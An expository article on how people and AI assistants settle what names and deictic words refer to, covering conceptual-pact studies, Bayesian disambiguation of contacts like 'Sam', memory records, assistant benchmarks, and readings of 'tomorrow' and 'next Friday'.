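Ibarra and Tanenhaus studied this kind of shift. Nine pairs of students built three-dimensional animal puzzles without being able to see each other's work. First they picked the right pieces out of a bin, not knowing what the pieces were for. One pair agreed to call a piece "the wrench" because of its shape. When they started building a lion, they began calling it "the leg", and neither partner remarked on the change. Pairs changed names more often once they began to build. On 16 occasions a piece turned out not to fit where the partners had thought it belonged, and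 each time they went straight back to the old name.

In a second experiment, fifteen pairs moved tiles with pictures of animals. After a pair had been calling one picture "the camel" for some time, a hidden tile might turn over to reveal another camel. Speakers added a distinguishing word to the name 19.6 percent of the time before a second picture of the same animal appeared, and 53.2 percent of the time afterwards. How often they had already used the plain name made no detectable difference.

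Brennan and Clark found that frequent use makes a name stick, but in a different situation. When the other shoes went away, "the penny loafer" was longer than necessary but still clear, whereas "the camel" could have meant either one once a second camel appeared. Partners seem to keep an old name until it might mislead. They also drop a clear name if another suits the job better, as with the wrench.

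### What people do with a computer partner

In another paper from 1996, Brennan reported that people readily adopted the terms of a partner they took to be a computer. Holly Branigan and colleagues explored why in five experiments, published in 2011. Participants alternated between naming pictures and choosing the ones a partner had named. The partner's replies were all scripted, but the experimenters told some participants that the partner was a person and others that it was a computer. Both groups tended to reuse the partner's names, but those who thought it was a computer did so more, especially if they thought it was not very capable.

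A user who copies an assistant's wording hasn't necessarily adopted it as their own. They may just be careful, since the assistant can presumably handle a word it has just used. If the assistant calls Monday's meeting "the weekly alignment session" and the user types "move the weekly alignment session", the user may just want the command to work.

People still make this kind of effort with modern systems. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, found that people wrote longer messages to OpenAI's GPT-5 than to other people. The instructions mentioned only a "partner", but 83 percent of those paired with the model guessed it was an AI. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, include a conversation about a basket shaped like a rabbit. The model twice asked whether the rabbit had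 little feet, and from the third round the human director included the feet in her description. By the fourth round she had stopped mentioning the rabbit's red eyes, but the model mentioned them again in its reply.

### Whether current models form pacts

Several groups have run the matching game with vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, had GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each play 50 games with a copy of itself. The partners had to find out which of their photographs they shared. Over three rounds, GPT-4.1 scored 15.0 points out of 18, close to the 16.6 that pairs of people scored. It used 800 words in about 15 turns, while people used 338 words in 74 turns. GPT-4.1 often gained points by copying its partner's answers when the correct answers happened to be the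 same, so a good score doesn't show that two partners have understood each other.

Three studies from 2026 used newer models. Jones and colleagues had pairs take turns describing ten tangram figures to each other over five blocks. The matcher could pick a figure but not reply, and both partners then learned whether the choice was right. Zeng and colleagues used twelve baskets and four rounds, kept the roles fixed, and let partners chat freely. Wang and colleagues compared 45 GPT-5 pairs with recordings of 42 human pairs playing another tangram game.

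| Study and model | Partners | Accuracy | Length of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 | Two people | 81% at first, 93% at the end | Fell from 20 words to 6 |
| | Two copies of the model | 56% at first, 99% by the fourth block | Fell from 58 words to 56 |
| | A person and the model | 54% at first, about 70% at the end | Still about 30 words at the end |
| Zeng and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Two people | 80% at first, over 90% at the end | Fell steadily |
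| | Two copies of the model | 92% at first, 77% at the end | Long throughout |
| | The model directs a person | 85% at first, then down about 15 points a round | Fell after the first round, then levelled off |
| | A person directs the model | Lowest of the four at first, with no improvement | Fell, but the conversations stayed long |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 | Two people | 99.8% overall | Fell to about 30% of the starting length |
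| | Two copies of the model | 95% overall | Stayed at about 90% of the starting length |

People shortened their descriptions in all three studies, but two copies of a model barely did. The studies reach different conclusions about whether the copies still formed pacts. Jones and colleagues think they did, even though their descriptions stayed long. The copies reused each other's words more than people did, and their errors fell from many to almost none. If they had merely described things alike from the start, they should have made few errors from the start.

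Wang and colleagues tested for pacts with a control that the other studies lacked. They took rounds from two different pairs describing the same figure at about the same stage of the game, and combined them as if the two speakers had been partners. Any shared wording between these speakers can't come from a shared history. In real human pairs, about one turn in five contained wording that the partners shared, and the odds of finding any were nearly seven times higher than in the artificial pairs. With GPT-5, about 98 percent of turns contained shared wording in both real and artificial pairs. Where people said "the batman", the model produced descriptions like "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch", and two copies writing descriptions that long were bound to share some words.

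This shows that overlap alone is poor evidence of a pact, but it doesn't rule out a pact among the copies. Scores were so close to 100 percent in both conditions that a shared history could hardly have raised them. A game ended as soon as a model revealed a figure's hidden label, so copies mentioned each figure only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 times for people. The rise from 56 to 99 percent in the Jones experiment also suggests that the copies learned something from their games. One could test for a pact by replacing one copy with a fresh one late in the game. If the newcomer did just as well, the others had no significant pact.

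The decline Zeng and colleagues found has at least two causes. In later rounds the model sometimes described the wrong basket or took the baskets out of order, which is a failure to keep its place rather than to agree on names. They had also turned off GPT-5.2's step-by-step reasoning so it would answer quickly. In follow-up games with high reasoning, two copies of the model finished with 100 percent accuracy, though Zeng and colleagues ran each of these variations no more than twice. When they paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell to 50 percent by the fourth round.

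Pairs of a person and a model matter most for assistants, and they consistently did worse than pairs of people. Jones and colleagues tried to close the gap by instructing GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. Two copies of the model with these instructions behaved much like people, shortening a long description of a figure to "leaping dancer". When the model played with a person, its messages were as short as a person's and accuracy improved a little, but it stayed well below the accuracy of two people. Jones and colleagues suspect that people and models see the figures differently. Under the original instructions, 68 percent of descriptions between people were comparisons, such as "the ice skater", against 5 percent between copies of the model.

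Such a difference would matter less in an office than in a tangram game. A spreadsheet has a file name and a location, so the assistant can identify it without having to see it as anything in particular. An assistant is also more often the listener than the speaker, and models seem to be better at listening. Zeng and colleagues describe a study by Hua and Artzi (2024) in which models often understood a partner's increasingly short names but rarely shortened their own.

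Training can change this. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a model based on Google's Gemma-3-12B, rewarding it both for being understood and for keeping its messages short. Rewarding both makes sense because a model, unlike a person, doesn't get tired of talking, so it has no reason to be brief unless someone gives it one. After training, the model developed short names that human listeners could follow. It was always the speaker in these games, so they don't show whether it would take up a name that a person proposed.

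### Calling a spreadsheet "the monster"

Suppose a user is working on a file called "Budget_2026_final_v7" and types, "Open the budget again, it's a monster." Here "monster" is a complaint, and the assistant would be wrong to treat it as a name. The next day the user types, "Add a tab to the monster." Now the user is proposing a name, and the assistant can help settle it, as the matchers did. If it replies, "I've added a tab to the monster (Budget_2026_final_v7)", the user can see which file it means and object if that's wrong. If the user carries on without objecting, they have a pact.

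Four things would show that the pact is real and not just a repeated word:

- On a later day, the user can say "the monster" without explaining, and the assistant finds the right file.
- An assistant without this history couldn't have done so. If the file were called "Monster budget", any assistant could find it, and success would say nothing about a pact.
- The assistant keeps the name for this user. When it emails the file to a colleague, it writes "the 2026 budget", because the colleague never agreed to "the monster".
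- The name can change. If the user starts a second enormous spreadsheet, the assistant should treat "the monster" as possibly ambiguous, however many times it has meant the first one.

When a user jokingly calls a file "the monster", finding the right file matters more than repeating the joke. The user may enjoy using the name and still prefer that the assistant didn't. The assistant also shouldn't coin a name and then act as if the user had accepted it, because the name isn't yet common ground.

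To keep the pact, the software needs a dated note, as with the lentil soup, rather than just "monster = budget file". If version 8 then replaces version 7, the assistant can work out that the user probably means the latest version of the budget. The note belongs to one user and should be available on every device where that user expects the assistant to remember it. Otherwise the assistant on the user's phone is like Metzing and Brennan's newcomer, who had no part in the pact, except that the user doesn't know the partner is new.

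A pact settles only what a name refers to. If the user says "send the monster", the assistant knows which file to attach, but it can't take the name as permission to choose the recipient.

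## Names and descriptions: which Sam, whose mother, that café

An assistant choosing a recipient usually has only an ordinary name to go on, and many people are called Sam. Yet a friend who hears "Sam's got a new job" seldom has to ask which Sam. Similarly, "that café near the park" could fit a dozen places, but the right listener still knows which one is meant.

### What makes one candidate stand out

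In 1970 the psychologist David Olson proposed that speakers say just enough to separate the thing they mean from the alternatives. To pick out a small circle beside a large circle and a small square, they have to say "the small circle". On this account, a phrase that fits several candidates equally well should fail.

*Changing Ideas about Reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) describes experiments by Clark, Schreuder and Buttrick (1983) in which people often understood a phrase that could have referred to several things. A student approached people on the Stanford campus, handed them a photograph of a garden with four kinds of flower, and asked, "How would you describe the colour of this flower?" When one flower in the photograph stood out slightly, people described it at once 55 percent of the time and otherwise asked which flower he meant. When no flower stood out, they answered without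 asking only 15 percent of the time.

Another photograph showed Ronald Reagan, then the US president, and his budget director, David Stockman, with equal prominence. When the student asked, "You know who this man is, don't you?", 80 percent of people answered "Reagan" and the rest asked which man he meant. When he asked, "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", 20 percent answered "Stockman", nobody answered "Reagan", and the rest asked which man he meant. The photograph and the words "this man" were the same each time, but the first question implied that people would know who the man was, and the second implied that they might not.

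*Audience Design in Meaning and Reference* (Clark and Murphy, 1982) gives an earlier account, in which two of 20 people took the doubtful question to be about Reagan. In both accounts, the wording turned people away from the more famous man, but the later figures show that it left most of them too unsure to answer.

Salience is how strongly one candidate stands out from the others for the speaker and listener at that moment. Clark and Murphy explain how a listener reasons from it. Suppose Anne points towards two men, one dressed as Napoleon, and tells Pierre, "Look at that man." Pierre assumes that Anne expects him to be able to tell which man she means. Only the costume would let him do that, so he concludes that she means the man wearing it.

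The user's brother may be the Sam in the contact list who comes to mind first. A user who says "Text Sam" assumes the assistant will know who Sam is. "Do I have a number for someone called Sam?" would be a strange way to ask about a brother, because the user isn't assuming the assistant knows this Sam. An assistant that ranked contacts only by how often the user writes to them would miss this difference and suggest the brother both times.

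### Why people say just "Sam"

In *Two Preferences in the Organization of Reference to Persons in Conversation* (1979), the sociologists Sacks and Schegloff found from recordings of everyday talk that people usually refer to someone with a single expression, such as "Joe", "my uncle" or "the dentist", though they could combine several. They also prefer an expression that lets the listener recognise the person, if they think the listener can. First names are short and recognisable, so people use them constantly. The name doesn't have to be unique, as long as this listener will think of the right person.

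A speaker who isn't sure the listener will recognize a name can say it with a questioning tone and pause briefly. The listener can then nod or say "uh huh". If the listener doesn't respond, the speaker tries something else. In one recording, a speaker mentions "Fords?", then "Mrs. Holmes Ford?", and then asks whether the listener knows the cellist. The listener replies, "Oh yes." Listeners can also start this process. A caller who asks for "Shorty" and hears "Who?" offers "Eddy?" and then "Woodward?" before the other person goes to fetch him.

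Sacks and Schegloff conclude that recognition matters more to speakers than brevity. When a name seems doubtful, speakers add one expression at a time until the listener knows who they mean, even though saying "someone" would be shorter. A user's tone of voice can show doubt about whether "Sam" is enough, but the assistant can miss this because a typed request has no tone and software that transcribes speech may lose it.

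However, *When personal names are mentioned in conversations* points out that people also use plain names when the listener is unlikely to recognise them, or can't. Sacks and Schegloff note that speakers may introduce a name so that they can use it later. A user who says "The new neighbour's called Sam" has introduced a Sam who may not be in their contacts.

The choice between a name and a description also reveals what the speaker knows. In an experiment with New York postcards that Isaacs and Clark published in 1987, partners adjusted their wording once they could tell who knew the city, and outsiders learned some of the names as they went along. Similarly, a user who says "Sam Patel, the plumber" knows the name but doubts that the assistant does, though the name alone may be enough next time.

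A more specific name or description than usual can also be a clue. Clark and Murphy remark that "Sit in the desk chair" sounds odd when there is only one chair, because "desk" suggests a contrast with other chairs. If a user who has always said "Sam" now says "Sam Ortiz", they have probably thought of another Sam.

### Working out "Text Sam"

An expression's candidate set contains everything it could refer to, given what the assistant knows. Suppose the set for "Sam" contains the user's brother, a colleague called Sam Ortiz, and a plumber called Sam Patel. Of the user's messages to these three, 70 percent go to the brother, 25 percent to the colleague and 5 percent to the plumber.

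But when talking to the assistant, the user calls the brother "Sammy" or "my brother" nine times out of ten, and hardly ever "Sam". The user calls the colleague plain "Sam" nine times out of ten. A careful speaker would say "Sam the plumber", but speakers often leave out words that a listener needs, so suppose the user calls the plumber plain "Sam" four times out of ten.

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two sets of figures:

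P(person | "Sam") = P("Sam" | person) × P(person) ÷ total

For each person, the assistant multiplies the chance that the user wants to text them by the chance that the user would then say "Sam". It then divides each product by the sum of the three products, 0.315.

| Candidate | Chance before the user says a name | Chance of saying plain "Sam" | Product | Chance after "Sam" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
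| Brother | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.070 | 0.22 |
| Colleague | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Plumber | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.06 |

The user most likely means the colleague, even though they write to the brother nearly three times as often. Whether 0.71 is high enough to send the text without checking depends on how much harm a wrong message would do.

The numbers are invented, and the answer is sensitive to how often the user calls the brother "Sam". If it were a third of the time instead of a tenth, the brother and the colleague would be about equally likely to be the person meant, so it matters where an assistant gets such figures.

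The assistant could estimate the starting chances from recent messages, giving older ones less weight. But it would need to count only the messages the user asks it to send. Someone who types to their brother all day may never ask the assistant to message him, in which case 0.70 is far too high.

The assistant could estimate how the user refers to each person from earlier requests in which the user confirmed or corrected the recipient. If it also counted every guess that the user let pass, it would treat unnoticed mistakes as correct. The user's messages to other people are a poor substitute, since someone may write "Sam" to their mother, who knows which Sam they mean, and still say "my brother" to the assistant. For a plumber the user has never mentioned, the assistant has to start from a general estimate and revise it as requests come in.

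The calculation also assumes that Sam is one of the three candidates. Sam might instead be the new neighbour, or somebody the user saved as "Flat 3", so an assistant should leave some probability for someone it hasn't found.

#### What the calendar adds

"I'm running late" makes most sense as a message to someone who is waiting. Suppose it is ten to twelve, the calendar shows a visit from the plumber at noon, and the user is 20 times as likely to send this message to someone they are about to meet as to anyone else. Multiplying the plumber's product by 20 raises it to 0.40, and his probability becomes 0.58, against 0.32 for the colleague and 0.10 for the brother. If the calendar showed a lunch with Sam Ortiz instead, the same step would raise the colleague's probability to 0.98.

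If the user has the plumber's entry open on the screen and knows that the assistant can see it too, this can also make plain "Sam" a natural thing to call him, just as "this flower" was natural for the one that stood out. Raising his naming figure from 0.4 to 0.9 brings the probability that the user means him to 0.75.

The assistant also must not count the same evidence twice. If a calendar entry, a confirmation email and a reminder all come from one appointment, multiplying the odds by 20 for each would make the assistant almost certain without good reason.

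Srivastava, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Listening Alone, Understanding Together*, built an assistant that uses the time, the user's location and the calendar to interpret phrases such as "after that" and "there". In computer-generated dialogues, it recognised 78 percent of the turns that needed such context, compared with 28 percent for a language model without special prompting. Its interpretations were 58 percent similar to the correct ones, compared with 66 percent for another prompting method. These figures compare whole methods, so they don't isolate the calendar's contribution.

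### Keeping both mothers in the record

An assistant faces the same uncertainty when it files a record, often long before anyone asks about it. *Time and Space* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a family in which "mom" can mean the user's mother or mother-in-law. The user's bank records include a transfer to a woman, listed under her legal name, with the note "mom living expenses". Software that must choose one person when it stores the transfer may well choose the mother.

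If the money went to the mother-in-law, the mistake is hard to find later because the record linking her account to the mother looks the same as a correct one. The software may file further payments to that account under the mother, which makes the link look better supported. If the user asks for "mom's account number" months later, they get the mother-in-law's.

Cheng and colleagues propose that the software should store the set of candidates and the evidence that would tell them apart. They illustrate this with invented records.

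| Record | What it adds |
|---|---|
| A family chat that mentions "mom" | It could be about either woman |
| The bank transfer | The payee is probably one of the two, but either could receive such a payment |
| A wedding photograph with a name on the back | It gives the mother-in-law's name |
| A hospital registration slip | It identifies the patient as the user's mother |

The software settles on one of the women only when a record such as the slip separates them or the user says which is which. It keeps the evidence so that a person can later check why it chose her. Storing who wrote each message also helps. If the user's wife writes "Mom's coming on Sunday", she probably means her own mother, the user's mother-in-law.

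When the user asks a question, the software would work out the answer for each candidate and ask for clarification only if the answers differ. If "mom" could mean either of two women and neither has phoned, the answer to "Did mom call today?" is no in both cases. "When is mom's birthday?" would need clarification. Each additional uncertain expression multiplies the combinations to check (three Sams and two hotels make six), so Cheng and colleagues limit the comparison to two uncertain expressions at a time.

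They also say the software should use additional evidence to decide who a name refers to, rather than choosing the most frequent or most recent candidate. That conflicts with the calculation for "Sam". The three Sams are different recipients, so under their rule the assistant would have to ask every time, even when one Sam has a probability of 0.98. They acknowledge that users will find an assistant pedantic if it asks too often, and that they haven't worked out when it should ask.

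The two approaches are compatible if the assistant uses probabilities to handle the current request but doesn't store the result as a fact. Then, if it picks the wrong Sam, it sends one bad message, but the mistake isn't saved in its records.

Software that commits to one person can still correct the choice later if it keeps the original records, but something has to prompt it to recheck them. A stored candidate set marks where doubt remains. Nobody has yet measured how much this helps. Cheng and colleagues have built a document search system, but the part that would track people and candidate sets is still only a design.

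### How well models find the right record

*SPIEval* (Ye, Sheng and colleagues, August 2026) tests how well models find such details on a phone. It has 250 tasks and 4,335 fictional records in ten apps, including contacts, text messages, notes and voicemail. To carry out "Call my manager", for example, a model has to identify the manager from meeting records, find the number in the contacts, and learn from a note that the user prefers video calls. On average, each task involves 17 records across six apps. The model succeeds only if every detail of its final action is correct.

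The best of the nine models, GPT-5.5, succeeded 57.3 percent of the time. The table compares the three strongest, each at its highest reasoning setting.

| What the task requires | Example | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of records | Save my manager's contact details | 70% | 74% | 69% |
| Choosing between similar records | Save someone's current number when several are on file | 72% | 73% | 59% |
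| Gathering details from many places | Save all the suppliers from this week's trip | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| Inferring a preference | Call my wife, by video as usual | 39% | 20% | 35% |
| Doing several things | Call Dad and transfer this month's living expenses | 33% | 23% | 32% |
| All tasks | | 57.3% | 53.1% | 52.3% |

Ye and colleagues give the human score as 100 percent because they kept a task only if a second researcher independently reached the same answer. The score therefore shows that the tasks have findable answers, but not that anyone handed a stranger's phone would get them all right.

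In 79 percent of the three models' failures, a detail such as a name or number was wrong. Ye and colleagues attribute these failures to the models finding the wrong information. They think models tend to accept a plausible record without checking for a better one. Every model did search less on the tasks it failed than on the tasks it solved.

Searching was a large part of the problem. When the researchers gave the models all the relevant records, average accuracy across all models and settings rose from 35.5 to 66.8 percent. Showing every search result at once, instead of five at a time, raised it only to 36.0 percent, so the models had more trouble choosing what to search for than paging through the results. A third of attempts still failed when the models had all the relevant records, so some of the wrong details must come from misreading the records or planning badly.

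In 98.5 percent of searches, the models looked for an exact string of text. Such a search for "Sam" finds "Samantha" but misses a contact saved as "Ortiz, S." and a message about "your brother". If the search misses the right person, the assistant can't identify him, however accurately it estimates the probability of each candidate it found.

The test can't measure whether the models could detect their own uncertainty, because the researchers told them to search thoroughly instead of asking the user. Most details also had only one accepted value, which affects how to interpret the scores.

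*MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 173 deliberately vague tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Slack and Instagram. Even GPT-5 sometimes failed to find information that was missing from the request but available in the apps.

### "That café near the park"

People also identify a person or thing by a past event. In an example from Clark and Murphy, Anne mentions to Pierre "the man you met yesterday". Pierre met many men yesterday, but Anne knows only about his meeting with Jacques, so she must mean Jacques.

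"Book that café near the park we went to yesterday" is harder for an assistant to interpret. The assistant wasn't there, so "we" means the user and somebody else. It has to work out who that was, which park they visited and which cafés are nearby. The sentence could also mean that they went to the café or only to the park. A card payment might show which, if the assistant can tell that the company name on the statement belongs to a café.

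In January 2026, Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues tested descriptions of this kind in *Frame of Reference* with IndiRef, a set of 400 questions based on recorded conversations from two games. In one game, two players who can't see each other's location try to meet in a virtual building. In the other, they look for differences between two pictures. A question might be about the sofa in "the second house that I visited". Changing "I" to "you" changes whose movements the model has to trace.

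Some answers depend on things the players only implied. If one player asks whether the other can see a pink towel in the bathroom, the second can infer that the first has been in a bathroom with one. People correctly answered 87.5 percent of the questions they checked. No model scored above 50 percent in every category, even with the whole conversation available. The best model score in any category was 58 percent, on questions about where things were.

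These scores are weak evidence about current assistants, because the models were small and are now old: Gemma 2 in three sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and QwQ with 32 billion. The original prompts also caused some of the weakness. When the researchers added worked examples and told Llama to keep the two speakers' information apart, its score on questions about location in the meeting game rose from 46 to 58 percent. Training Llama on about 600 artificial questions brought the score to 66 percent.

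Mohapatra and colleagues' more useful result for assistant design comes from comparing ways to store a conversation. They asked the original Llama model the same questions about location while varying the kind of memory it had.

| What the model had to work from | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 46% |
| A structured record of things and how they relate | 38% |
| A summary | 34% |
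| Excerpts that shared words with the question | 20% |
| Excerpts that resembled the question in meaning | 8% |

The excerpts probably worked badly because the details that identify a thing can be far apart in a conversation. One excerpt mentions the café and another the park, and neither connects them. Larger models may handle the whole conversation better, but they will still need a stored record once a user's history spans years.

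As with the lentil soup, the assistant would need a dated note to make the booking, in this case one recording that the user went to the Bluebell Café with Priya after a walk in Victoria Park.

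## Dates, "here" and "tomorrow": finding the point a user speaks from

A user who mentions the café "we went to yesterday" also expects the assistant to know which day that was. "Yesterday" means a different date every day, and "here" means a different place whenever the user moves. Linguists call such words deictic expressions, because their referents depend on who says them, where and when. Philosophers tend to call them indexicals. The deictic centre is the speaker, place and time from which a listener works out these referents. If a user in Leeds types "Book a table near here for tomorrow" on Wednesday 9 December 2026, the centre is that user, in Leeds, on that Wednesday, so the table should be in Leeds on the 10th.

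To handle a request that uses words like "here" or "tomorrow", an assistant has to solve three problems. It has to work out the user's place and time, and will fail if it counts from London time for a user who has flown to Tokyo. It has to choose the intended meaning of a phrase such as "next Friday", which has two accepted meanings. It also has to compute the date or time correctly, which is harder on nights when the clocks change. A good calendar program can do the computing, but it can't determine which Friday the user meant.

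### "Tomorrow" after midnight

Suppose the user is still up at 00:30 on Thursday 10 December and types, "Wake me at seven tomorrow." The user almost certainly means seven on Thursday morning, six and a half hours away, because it still feels like Wednesday to someone who hasn't been to bed. If the assistant goes by the date and sets the alarm for Friday, the user will oversleep. But the assistant can't treat everything before dawn as part of the previous day, because a nurse whose calendar shows a shift until eight that morning can't mean Thursday at seven.

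Some developers settle such cases with fixed rules. *MemFuse* (2026) describes a system that answers questions by combining records from several sources. Its instructions assign a phrase such as "Friday night" to Friday even if the events may have run past midnight. They also define night as 18:00 to 23:59 and midnight to 05:59 as "pre-dawn", so 00:30 does not count as night even for a user who is still up.

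Travel changes the centre too. The Christian Science Monitor's *Schedulers stumble over what 'next' week means* gives the example of someone in Boston at 9 p.m. on a Monday talking to someone in Tokyo. "Tomorrow" is Tuesday for the first and Wednesday for the second. An assistant can confuse two time zones even with a single user. At 08:00 on Thursday in Tokyo, it is 23:00 on Wednesday in London. If a Londoner visiting Tokyo asks for a taxi "tomorrow" and the assistant counts from the home time zone in the user's profile, it will book the taxi for Thursday instead of Friday.

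The day and the hour may need different centres. A user who is at home in London on Wednesday morning, and flying to New York that afternoon, types, "Wake me at seven tomorrow." "Tomorrow" is Thursday, but "seven" is New York time, because the user will be sleeping there. Seven in London would be two in the morning in New York. The assistant needs the flight booking to get this right.

So the surrounding software has to give the model the time and the user's current time zone as well as today's date. Without the date, a model may not even have one consistent idea of the year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that models learn one notion of the year from the text they first train on and another in later training, and that the two rely on different internal mechanisms. Existing methods of updating the later notion do not change the earlier one.

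### "Here" and "this one"

"Here" usually means where the user is, but it can also mean a place the user is looking at on a screen. Someone in Leeds who is viewing a Lisbon hotel online and asks "What's the weather like here in March?" is asking about Lisbon. The assistant can tell this only if it knows what is on the screen.

The choice between words like "this" and "that" depends on distance from the speaker and, in some languages, from the listener. English speakers tend to say "this pen" for a pen within reach and "that pen" for one further away. Japanese has a third word, *sono*, for things near the listener. Watanabe, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models that take pictures and text choose these words as people do. They made 60 images of a disk placed 25 centimetres,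 1.5 metres or 2.75 metres away on a long desk, and asked four models to name it in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

People switch from "this" to "that" as the disk moves away, but the models changed their choices much less. In Japanese and Korean, the models almost never used the word for distant things, except for one model in Japanese. The models were fairly small open ones, and none correctly named the colour and shape in more than 50 of the 60 images. The test also measured how models speak rather than how they understand. The results are still a reason for some caution about an assistant that looks through a phone's camera while the user says "What's that?"

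### Other people's "tomorrow"

When an assistant reads a user's mail, it has to interpret many words, such as "here" and "tomorrow", from the sender's place and time. If Sam Ortiz writes "Lunch tomorrow?" on Monday 7 December and the user asks about the message on Wednesday, Sam meant Tuesday, so the lunch has passed. An assistant that counted from the day it read the message would wrongly put the lunch on Thursday.

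In English, quotation marks show the same shift. "Peter says that I am smart" is about the person speaking, but "Peter says, 'I am smart'" is about Peter. Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025) used this contrast in *Un-considering Contextual Information* to test GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They wrote 100 sentences for each of the words "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow", with and without quotation marks. Each sentence followed one of two background stories, for a total of 1,600 multiple-choice questions.

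The correct answer depended only on the quotation marks, and the stories were included to mislead. A reader may expect an arrogant Peter to be praising himself and a kind Peter to be praising the speaker.

| Word | How the models did |
|---|---|
| "I" | 99 percent correct on average without quotation marks. With them, three of the four still did well, but DeepSeek-V3 fell to 17 percent when the story pointed the wrong way |
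| "You" | Worse than "I", especially inside quotation marks, and easily misled by the story |
| "Here" | Without quotation marks, the models followed the story almost completely. With them, they did better |
| "Tomorrow" | The models nearly always counted from the person reporting the words, even inside quotation marks. Two of them did so every time |

The mistake with "tomorrow" would put Sam's lunch on Thursday. Newer models have replaced all four, so the scores are weak evidence about today's assistants, but the design would still make a useful test. The user's language also matters. In Turkish, "I" can refer to the person whose words someone is reporting, even without quotation marks, and Oğuz and colleagues note that models did very badly in an earlier test of this, *Do LLMs Recognize me, When I is not me* (2024).

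In *Temporal Understanding Under Deictic Frame of Reference*, Zhang and Rayz (2025) told four models that the current time was, for example, 1905, and asked them to rate how close an event was to that time, from 0 to 1. They then changed the current time and asked again. The ratings peaked at the stated present and fell on both sides, as they should, though for some models they became erratic beyond about 50 years. The models can evidently use a centre that someone states for them, but a test on a scale of years can't show whether they would find the right day for Sam's lunch.

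### "Next Friday" said on a Wednesday

Even when the centre is settled, a phrase may have two readings. On Wednesday 9 December 2026, "Move it to next Friday" can mean the 11th or the 18th. Some people count from today, so "next Friday" is the first Friday to come, the 11th. Others count from the current week, so the 11th is "this Friday" and "next Friday" is the 18th.

The Christian Science Monitor reports that people in Scotland, Northern Ireland and much of the United States are likely to use "next Saturday" for the later of the two coming Saturdays, while people in southern England tend to mean the nearer one. Other phrases can indicate which meaning a speaker uses. Someone in Scotland or Northern Ireland may call the nearer Saturday "Saturday first", and someone who uses "next Saturday" for the nearer one may call the later one "Saturday week". Region is only a rough guide, because the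 article puts Americans in both groups at different points and cites the Oxford English Dictionary for the claim that the contrast between "this" and "next" is spreading.

How far away the day is also matters. In *See you next Tuesday*, a bachelor's thesis at Lund University, Wohlin (2019) asked people to interpret "next" and "last" with the names of days and months. The phrases were most ambiguous when the nearest candidate was three or four days away, or five to seven months, and least ambiguous at one day or one month. One likely reason is that a speaker has a better word for a day that is very close. On Thursday the 10th, a user who meant the 11th would normally say "tomorrow", so "next Friday" points to the 18th. The listener has less to go on if it is Wednesday the 9th, and much less if it is Monday the 7th, when there is no such word for the 11th.

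An assistant can learn which habit a user has. Suppose that 70 percent of people from the user's region count by weeks and the rest count by days, and that each person keeps to their habit nine times out of ten. If nothing else favours either date, the chance that "next Friday" means the 18th is:

0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.66

Suppose that last month the assistant took "next Tuesday" to mean the nearest Tuesday and the user replied, "No, the week after." Someone who counts by weeks would mean the later day nine times in ten, and someone who counts by days would mean it one time in ten. The odds that this user counts by weeks are therefore 0.70 × 0.9 to 0.30 × 0.1, or 21 to 1, a probability of about 95 percent. Replacing 0.70 and 0.30 with 0.95 and 0.05 raises the chance that the user means the 18th from 66 to 86 percent.

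The percentages are invented, but they show how much an assistant can learn from one correction. It learns less if the user made the correction on a day when almost everyone would have meant the later date, so it should record the day of the conversation as well as the answer. The user's calendar can also outweigh their habit. If they are on holiday from the 14th, they are much more likely to mean the 11th.

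Developers often write as though phrases such as "next Tuesday" had only one reading. *PACE* (2026), which is about hidden conflicts in user requests, includes rules for checking dates in its test cases that resolve such phrases by "the most natural interpretation for an ordinary assistant user". But users in Glasgow and Brighton may interpret the same phrase differently. Questions about the past cause less trouble because the tense helps identify the day. *MemFuse* tells its model to take a plain weekday as the most recent one, which is sensible for "What did I spend on Friday?" but would be wrong for "Am I free on Friday?"

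### A meeting "moved forward two days"

Psychologists have studied another ambiguous scheduling phrase for more than twenty years. If next Wednesday's meeting has been "moved forward two days", some English speakers say it is now on Monday and others say Friday. The usual explanation is that people picture time in two ways. Those who picture themselves moving towards the future take "forward" to mean the direction they are going, so they say Friday. Those who picture events moving towards them take it to mean closer, so they say Monday.

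Feist and Duffy (2015), in *Moving beyond 'Next Wednesday'*, trace the question to a 1998 experiment by McGlone and Harding. People tended to answer Friday after reading sentences such as "We passed the deadline two days ago", and Monday after reading sentences such as "The deadline passed two days ago". Duffy and Evans (2016) describe an experiment by Boroditsky and Ramscar in which people who had imagined moving towards an object also became more likely to answer Friday.

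Feist and Duffy tested the effect of wording by giving 360 university administrators in Newcastle one version each of the question, combining one of nine verbs with "forward" or "backward". Both words affected the answer, and the effect of each depended on the other. "Brought forward" drew more Monday answers than "brought backward", but "taken forward" drew fewer than "taken backward". An assistant therefore can't tell the direction from "forward" alone.

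They then asked 108 students to imagine an email about the change. When a colleague had moved the meeting, 75 percent answered Monday. When "you" had moved it, 44 percent did, and when "I" had moved it, 56 percent did. So the same person may read the phrase differently in a message they receive and in one they send.

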